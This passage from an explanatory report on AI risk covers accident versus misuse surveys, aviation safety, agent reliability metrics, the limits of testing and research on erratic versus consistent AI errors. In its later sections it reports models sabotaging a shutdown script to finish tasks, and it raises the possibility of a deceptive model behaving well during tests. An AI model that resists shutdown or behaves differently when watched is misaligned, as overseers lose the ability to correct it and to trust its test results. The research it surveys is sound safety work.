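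Much of the difference comes from the size of the event. Fifty deaths is roughly the toll of one bad train crash, and a faulty control system could cause that without any rare combination of circumstances. To kill a million people, a fault would probably have to spread through many systems while nobody stopped it, whereas an attacker with a pathogen could deliberately try to kill that many. So one can consistently believe that accidents will cause as many 50-death events as misuse does, and that misuse will cause more of the million-death events. But both surveys use the same $100 billion threshold, so size can't explain the whole difference.

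The comparison also depends on how each study grouped the risks. The Delphi study put cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and bioweapons in one class, while LEAP listed cyberattacks, military systems and deliberate weaponisation separately. Combining LEAP's three answers would make misuse look like a larger danger, though a military system can also kill the wrong people by mistake. Infrastructure errors were a single answer in LEAP, but in the Delphi study they could fall under lack of robustness, misalignment, overreliance on AI or interactions between several AI systems.

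LEAP also asked for the likely cause of one event, while the Delphi study asked for a separate probability for each risk. Those risks can overlap, because a single disaster might involve a cyberattack, a race between companies and a system with dangerous capabilities.

The two surveys' percentages don't fit together well. Multiplying the LEAP experts' 62% by one in four gives roughly a 16% chance of a 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a deadline about a year earlier and a much higher death threshold. Some of this gap could come from non-physical harms, which only the Delphi study counted, and from adding up losses over several years. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to trust the rankings within each survey more than the percentages.

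Taken together, the surveys put the risk from misuse modestly above the risk from accidents for the very largest harms of the next few years, and put the two about level for disasters on the scale of a plane crash. They don't show that a developer should spend more on preventing misuse than on preventing accidents. The Delphi study didn't cover which safeguards would work, and its experts expected mitigations to cut the two risks by similar proportions, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment.

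### Counting past incidents

Another way to compare accident and misuse is to count past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. A language model reads each report and sorts it by cause, type of harm and severity. The project's description highlights both the prevalence of system safety problems and trends in intentional misuse.

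A tally of incidents by intent is an unreliable measure of how common accidents and misuse are. Members of the public and specialists submit the reports voluntarily, so the database contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. A deepfake of a politician will probably be included, but a wrong answer that a user spots and ignores won't be, nor will an agent's mistake that a company quietly fixes. This makes accidents look rarer than they are. Successful misuse can also be missed, because a competent fraudster doesn't tell the victim that a language model wrote the emails.

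Even if every incident were reported, it would be unclear what to count. If a faulty update gives bad answers to a million people, an incident database may show one incident. If 20 criminals use the same voice-cloning program on 20 victims, it may show 20. Counting reports makes the first case look much smaller than the second, even though its single fault caused a million failures.

The labels are also uncertain, because news reports often don't say what a developer knew or wanted, and the language model has to infer it from the text. The MIT AI Risk Initiative checks some of the classifications and uses the mistakes to improve the program, but it has not completed a systematic validation and describes the patterns as indicative only.

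Incident counts are most useful for finding types of failure that designers overlooked. They can't show whether accident or misuse is the larger danger in the most extreme cases, because no AI disaster has killed a million people.

### How safer aircraft changed the balance

Aviation has a much longer record, and investigators examine almost every fatal airline crash. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation, training and investigation prevented accidents that used to kill hundreds of people every year.

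As airline accidents became rarer, deliberate acts caused a larger share of airline deaths. In 1985 a bomb killed all 329 people on Air India Flight 182, but 520 people died that summer in one accident, the crash of Japan Air Lines Flight 123 after a faulty repair. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 136 deaths in airline accidents in 2015. That count excluded two deliberate acts, the destruction of a Russian airliner over Egypt and the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, which together killed 374 people. Deliberate acts therefore caused about 73% of that year's 510 deaths.

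Deliberate and accidental air disasters are both now so rare that the share of deaths caused deliberately varies widely from year to year. One year with two deliberate disasters exaggerates the trend. A few years later, a badly designed control system caused two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

If accidents kill 900 people a year and deliberate acts kill 100, deliberate acts cause 10% of the deaths. If engineers then reduce accidental deaths to 100, that share rises to 50%, even though deliberate acts kill no more people than before. The same could happen with AI. If developers remove most ordinary faults, misuse will make up a larger share of the remaining harm, and people may wrongly conclude that misuse is increasing or that work on reliability was a waste of money.

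The comparison with aviation is limited because airlines control who enters a cockpit, whereas AI companies sell access to millions of strangers. The number of people who can use a capable model has also grown quickly, while the number who could deliberately crash an airliner has not. This suggests that misuse of AI could increase both in absolute terms and relative to accidents.

### The locked door on Germanwings Flight 9525

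Until 2001, a determined passenger could force their way into many airliner cockpits. After the September 11 attacks, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist intruders and small-arms fire. This defence against misuse depends on the dangerous person being in the cabin.

The designers also had to think about accidents. If both pilots passed out behind a locked door, nobody could reach them. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside could therefore type an emergency code into a keypad, and the door would open after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit responded. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the designers gave the pilots a switch that refused entry and disabled the keypad for five minutes.

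On March 24, 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320, was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. Shortly after it reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet, the captain left the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, alone in the cockpit. Lubitz set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, far below the mountains ahead.

The captain came back and asked to be let in. Lubitz did not open the door or answer the air traffic controllers. The cockpit voice recorder picked up knocking, calls to open the door and finally violent blows against it. The door held, as its designers had intended. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

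Nothing had malfunctioned. The autopilot flew to the altitude Lubitz had selected, and the cockpit door lock kept the captain out, as Lubitz intended. The French investigators found that Lubitz had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Neither he nor any of his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities.

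The door reduced one deliberate danger and made another worse, but the emergency code shows that the conflict extends to accidents. Every feature that helps a rescuer reach unconscious pilots also helps a hijacker, so stopping hijackers can delay a rescue. Nobody can count the hijackings the doors prevented, so these problems do not show that the doors were a bad idea.

After the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A year later, it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing their own risks. A second person can open the door for a locked-out captain, but this also brings cabin crew into the cockpit more often, so the airline has to trust more people.

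AI developers face a similar choice when they decide who may override a system. Suppose a hospital's medication agent accepts commands only from two verified administrators. This makes sabotage harder, but a night nurse who sees the agent ordering a wrong dose can't stop it. The hospital could instead let any staff member pause the agent but allow only administrators to change its instructions. A saboteur could then interrupt the service but not choose the doses, which is a good trade as long as the hospital can manage safely while the agent is paused.

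## How reliable capable systems are and how that can be shown

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure over a stated time or number of tasks. On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable model usually fails less often than its predecessor. But people give a better model more work, harder work and more freedom to act, so the total harm from malfunctions can rise while the failure rate falls.

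### Failure rate, number of tasks and harm per failure

The expected harm from malfunctions is the number of tasks, times the share that fail, times the average harm per failure. Suppose a company has an agent sort 1,000 invoices a month. The agent gets 5% of them wrong and each mistake costs $100 to fix, so malfunctions cost $5,000 a month. A better model gets only 1% wrong. The company therefore gives it 20,000 invoices a month and lets it pay them too, and a wrong payment costs $500 on average. The failure rate has fallen by four fifths, but malfunctions now cost $100,000 a month.

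The company may still be pleased, because the cost per invoice is $5 in both cases and it gets 20 times as much work done. The increase matters more to people who are harmed by the mistakes but don't share in the savings, such as a small supplier whose payment went to the wrong account.

The harm from each failure also tends to grow because people stop checking the system's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that programmers review a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, whereas nobody reviews an unattended agent's work before it reaches the customer. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

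The average harm per failure is hard to estimate from experience. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 9,999 out of every 10,000 failures cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is then about $110. A company that has seen 300 failures has a 97% chance of having seen only $10 failures, so it will probably estimate the average at $10.

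### Twelve ways to measure an agent

Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this leaves out much of what a user needs to know. One agent with 60% accuracy might complete the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, so a company could give it only those tasks. Another might complete each of the 100 tasks on three attempts out of five, and nobody would know which attempts to trust.

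Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, they divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether attempts take those actions in the same order |
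| Consistency | Resources | Whether attempts cost similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much remains when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
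| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between stated confidence and the result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the score on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that completes the same 60 of 100 tasks every time scores 1, because *p* is either 1 or 0 for each task. An agent that completes every task on three attempts out of five has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04.

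Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still have a high average score.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26.

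Each agent attempted every task five times, with random word choice switched off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check whether it had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. No company's models stood out from the others.

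Some kinds of reliability improved. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But outcome consistency stayed low, meaning agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways and don't always use the same one.

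Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when a user rephrased a request. One might expect the reverse from a human worker. Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse at it. This ability matters to anyone who plans to let an agent act alone when it is confident and send the other cases to a person.

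### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ in how easily people can work around their failures, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would not need this separate measurement, but they say no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks.

The formula for outcome consistency is more of a problem, because an agent's score can fall when the agent improves. An agent that always fails at a task scores 1 on it. If the next version succeeds on three attempts out of five, the score drops to 0.04, though any user would prefer the new version. The score recovers only as the agent gets close to succeeding every time. If agents are starting to succeed sometimes at many hard tasks they used to always fail, accuracy will rise while consistency falls, which may explain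 part of the gap between the two trends. The finding doesn't depend entirely on the formula, which can't explain why agents have trouble with rephrased requests or misjudge their own success.

The measure of harm is also crude. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so deleting a company's database can count for no more than four trivial violations. Consistency isn't always desirable either, since someone who asks for birthday party ideas doesn't want the same ten every time.

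Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small number of benchmarks and the use of only one set of surrounding software for each. They also corrected their consistency calculation after four readers spotted a mistake in an earlier version. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns more broadly that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. For example, when Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed tasks from τ-bench, almost all the agents became more predictable, because some had solved a task correctly and confidently said so, but lost marks to an incorrect answer key.

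For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the same review adds two dimensions, recoverability (how well a system can return to normal after a failure) and governability (how well people can control it). Both seem worth adding. A wrong refund that staff can reverse in a minute is a different kind of failure from one that empties an account, even if the agent makes both equally often.

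### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured newer agents on its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

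Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These figures don't mean that 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks failed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded cases where the classification was uncertain.

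The increase since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and people who learn which tasks suit an agent will see more successes even if the agent stays the same. The figures can also understate improvement if researchers give a better agent harder problems.

Meanwhile, researchers are delegating much more work to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts average use at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. That figure measures running time rather than tasks, but if the number of two-to-four-hour tasks had also grown elevenfold while the share that agents didn't finish alone fell from 77% to 54%, the number they didn't finish alone would have grown almost eightfold. Most of these probably only take up some of a researcher's time,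 but the same growth would be more worrying in a hospital or a bank.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

OpenAI's agents did worse on the longer tasks, and one simple reason is that longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, steps fail independently, and a single failed step makes the whole task fail, then an agent completes a 1,000-step task with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could fail on only about one step in 100,000.

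Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, turned this idea into a model of how agents fail, using data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR. METR's researchers timed skilled people on programming and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated each agent's 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

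In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. If *T* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

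(1/2)^(*t*/*T*).

Setting this equal to 0.99 and solving for *t* gives about *T*/70. So an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR found, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR has since estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period after 2023, which would shorten the delay to a little over two years.

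The model fits METR's data fairly well for something so simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

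### When the failure rate changes during a task

Recovery can make an enormous difference to the arithmetic. Suppose the agent with a 0.1% failure rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its failed steps. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. (Taking a vote among several attempts at each step can also remove errors, provided the attempts don't share the same mistake.)

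If the agent repairs the same share of its mistakes throughout a task, its failure rate is lower but still constant. The constant-rate model does not fit if failures become less likely as the task goes on. This could happen if the agent understands the problem better after three hours than it did at the start, or has written tests that catch its later mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) looked for such a change by fitting METR's data to a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times. Under this curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

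exp(−(λ*t*)^*k*).

λ sets how quickly failures occur overall, and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower λ, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

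This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents are probably better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts but worse at short ones. Because the 50% horizon is fixed, if more of the failures happen early, the agent must fail more often on short tasks to reach the same 50%.

The consequences for high reliability are severe. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. The two curves then imply the following task lengths:

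| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 103 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 49 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 17 seconds |

The figures in the bottom row are too uncertain to take literally. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 320-minute figure is 170 to 729 minutes, and the 99% figures extrapolate far from the middle of the data. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that each fit better for seven of the 14 models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Hamilton estimates that finding out which curve is right would take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

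It is also unclear whether agents become more reliable as they work. Ord had pointed out earlier that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks and usually fails within the first hour at the other half. Most failures will come early, and the tasks still running after the first hour will nearly all be easy ones. The failure rate falls even though the agent hasn't learned or repaired anything. The same applies to METR's human data, which combine workers of different ability.

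So the half-life model works best as a rough guide near the 50% horizon, and a developer who needs 99% success has to measure it directly. Newer models are harder to measure because METR needs longer and longer tasks to find their limits. In January 2026, METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was struggling to make its evaluations keep up with new models.

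### How many successes prove that failure is rare

Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.5%, since an agent with that rate has a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Statisticians set an upper limit on the rate by calculating how high it would have to be to make such a clean record unlikely.

If each task fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After *n* tasks without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 tasks, the limit is 1%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

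By this standard, common benchmarks are far too small to establish high reliability. A perfect score on all 165 GAIA tasks would show that an agent's failure rate is below about 2%, and a perfect score on the 26 sound tasks in τ-bench would show only that it is below about 11%. Repeating each task five times helps less than it seems to, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again.

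The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because users ask for things that no tester thought of, and a plausible but wrong answer can be mistaken for a success. A misaligned model might even behave better during a test than afterwards, in which case even a large number of successful trials would be weak evidence about its later behaviour.

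### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

Aviation standards are far stricter than one failure in 1,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single machine or 340 years for 1,000 machines running in parallel.

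Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also considered two ways around this problem, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failures become rarer, and extend the trend into the future. They found that such models still need too much testing.

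The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail in the same hour. Butler and Finelli showed, however, that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, because someone would have to observe joint failures, which are too rare to observe.

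The computer scientist Bev Littlewood came to a similar view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writing that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". In a 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50%.

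Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether an assessor could reach the required level by combining tests with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar products. They concluded that this helps but is not enough to reach that level.

Airliners have relied on software for decades, and it has rarely caused a crash, even though nobody could have shown in advance by testing that it would be so reliable. Regulators partly make up for this limit of testing by inspecting how engineers specify, write and check each piece of code. Such inspection provides less assurance for a language model, because no engineer wrote its weights.

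### Copies and updates

AI has one advantage over aircraft in testing, because a developer can run many copies at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. For a harmless task with a clear right answer, such as checking arithmetic, this might be good evidence of reliability. For any other task, the testers would have to invent enough realistic situations and judge the results correctly, or count failures among real users, who would bear any harm those failures caused.

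Relying on real users has another limit, which running more copies doesn't remove. Suppose 5,000 hospitals use the same model for two months without a fatal error. The rule of three allows up to three fatal errors over the same number of hours, so the record is still consistent with about one death every 20 days across all the hospitals. With 50,000 hospitals, the upper limit on each hospital's rate of fatal errors would be ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many hospitals, so the overall limit would still be three deaths in two months.

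Only a longer record can lower that limit, and developers seldom leave a model unchanged for long. Strictly speaking, every update restarts the count, because the clean record is evidence about the old version. Even a small change can matter. When Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its messages short, the agent became worse at programming, although its weights stayed the same. The count also restarts when users' work changes, since a spotless record on prescriptions for adults is little evidence that an agent is reliable on prescriptions for children.

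In practice, some of the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. A developer can run both versions on the same inputs and examine every difference in their outputs, which is much less work than testing the new one from scratch. But if the old version had a failure rate of one in a million, the comparison would need about three million inputs to show that the new one is comparably good. A hospital could refuse updates to build up a longer record with one version, but it would then keep every known fault that the updates repair.

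## Erratic failure and consistent failure

Two systems can fail equally often and still need different repairs. Asking a model for a drug dose several times may expose a mistake if its answers vary, but it won't help a nurse who gets the same wrong dose every time. Researchers disagree about which pattern very capable systems will mostly follow. This matters for loss of control because a system that pursues an unintended aim would probably keep going wrong in the same direction.

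### Bias and variance

Bias is the difference between a system's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Two thermometers are in a room at 20°C. One always reads 23°C, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The other reads 23°C or 17°C equally often, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. Averaging nine independent readings reduces the erratic thermometer's mean squared error to 1, but the steady one's stays at 9 because its readings still average 23°C.

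Most real systems mix erratic and consistent failure. A thermometer that reads 23°C three times out of four and 17°C otherwise has an average reading of 21.5°C, which gives a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 6.75. Averaging many readings can remove the variance but not the bias.

### The Hot Mess experiments

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this division to study how AI models fail. The researchers did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

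The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes such as a wish to survive. Each model answered each question at least 30 times, because a single attempt can't show whether a mistake is consistent.

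The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Since harder questions also take longer, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were more incoherent. When the researchers instead used the models' settings to increase reasoning, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4.

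In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance. Bias also fell faster than variance with size in small models trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As size increased, the models' knowledge of where the lowest point was improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably.

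The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As with thermometers, averaging reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group but left bias unchanged. This is harder to do with an agent's actions, because a company can't repeat an action such as a payment 32 times and average the results.

### The comparison with industrial accidents

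Hägele and colleagues regard their results as some evidence that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that a model may still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal if it was trained to.

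The idea comes from an essay on the "hot mess theory of intelligence" by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a superintelligent system would single-mindedly pursue one goal. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that people are the most intelligent animals and yet have changing, conflicting aims.

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein ran what he described as a pilot experiment. He asked a few scientists to list 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five volunteers ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains each one's behaviour. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and a clever creature's behaviour may look incoherent because people don't understand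 its plans.

A less coherent system can be more dangerous. One participant in a later discussion agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more powerful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this by treating effectiveness as roughly a system's capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. On that account, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

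### Whether "incoherence" means what it seems to

The best-known criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong. RobertM objected that the technical term "incoherence" has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, although it would rarely be far wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

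The problem is clearest on a task that a model can only pass or fail. If the model fails with probability *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). The total error is *q*, so error-incoherence is 1 − *q*, the success rate. A model that fails one time in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, even if it does the same harmful thing every time it fails.

The measure is more informative across many tasks. A model that always passes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of 0, whereas a model with an even chance of passing each task scores 50%. Error-incoherence is close to the outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, and it is little evidence of whether a model has a goal.

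Members of the research team replied to the post. One accepted that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team later adopted "error-incoherence" and revised its own blog post. Another member apologised for sloppy writing in the original version but defended the substance of the research, arguing that an unwanted goal is less dangerous if it differs between copies of a model and changes over time. This seems right, because copies with conflicting goals would find it harder to carry out a long plan together.

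David Johnston, another participant, argued in further defence that a highly competent system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, and so would have little reason to vary its behaviour. If capable models mostly fail erratically, that is some evidence against this kind of misalignment. RobertM replied that a deceptive model could behave well during tests and make only harmless, random-looking mistakes. Another reader noted that skilled play can require randomness. A poker player who never bluffs is easy to beat, so a perfect player would vary their choices from hand to hand.

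### Other explanations for the variation

Errors may vary more in long attempts because of the question rather than the length of the reasoning. Some questions have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several others that take a longer argument to reach. Any model's long attempts at such a question would produce more varied mistakes than its short ones. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

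A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias, not variance. One reader overlooked this when calling the result trivial on the grounds that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

Error-incoherence also groups together failures that need different fixes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, or it may never look up a fact that would have changed its decision. It may also resolve a conflict between two rules differently on different attempts. Researchers could tell these cases apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, and seeing which failures disappear.

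Bias on a benchmark is equally hard to interpret. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably lacks the relevant knowledge, and its error is no reason to suspect that it aims at the wrong answer. A larger model that answers correctly has lower bias, but this shows nothing about its aims. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets and that they can't confidently use it to measure open-ended or hidden goals.

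Even a perfectly coherent model can vary in its behavior. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) suggests ambiguity and indifference as possible causes. In one earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. Most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

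Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, the answers fell under a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

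Models that other researchers had trained on narrow, harmful material did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Another, trained to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when a user asked who the model was. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but these results suggest that some of them have no stable aim to study.

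Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size. This weakens the case that larger models are less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues had already said that the effect of size varied. It does little to weaken the finding about long tasks, because the 175 questions were short and involved no tools.

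### Agents that repeat their mistakes

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) also found both kinds of failure in agents, by comparing repeated attempts at the same tasks across 11 families of leading models. An agent's choice of tools varied most on tasks it sometimes completed, and its failed attempts at those tasks drifted gradually away from the approach that usually worked. On tasks it never completed, the agent tended to take the same wrong approach each time.

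Consistency can therefore mislead a user who takes agreement between runs as a sign of correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models. For each model, the study classed a task as consistent if repeated runs used at most two different sequences of actions. Of the 61 such cases among the hard tasks, the scoring program marked 52 wrong, and about 70% of those were real mistakes.

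These agents may have lacked the ability to do the task. Consistent failure is more worrying when a model can do what its developers want but does something else.

### A model that follows its grader

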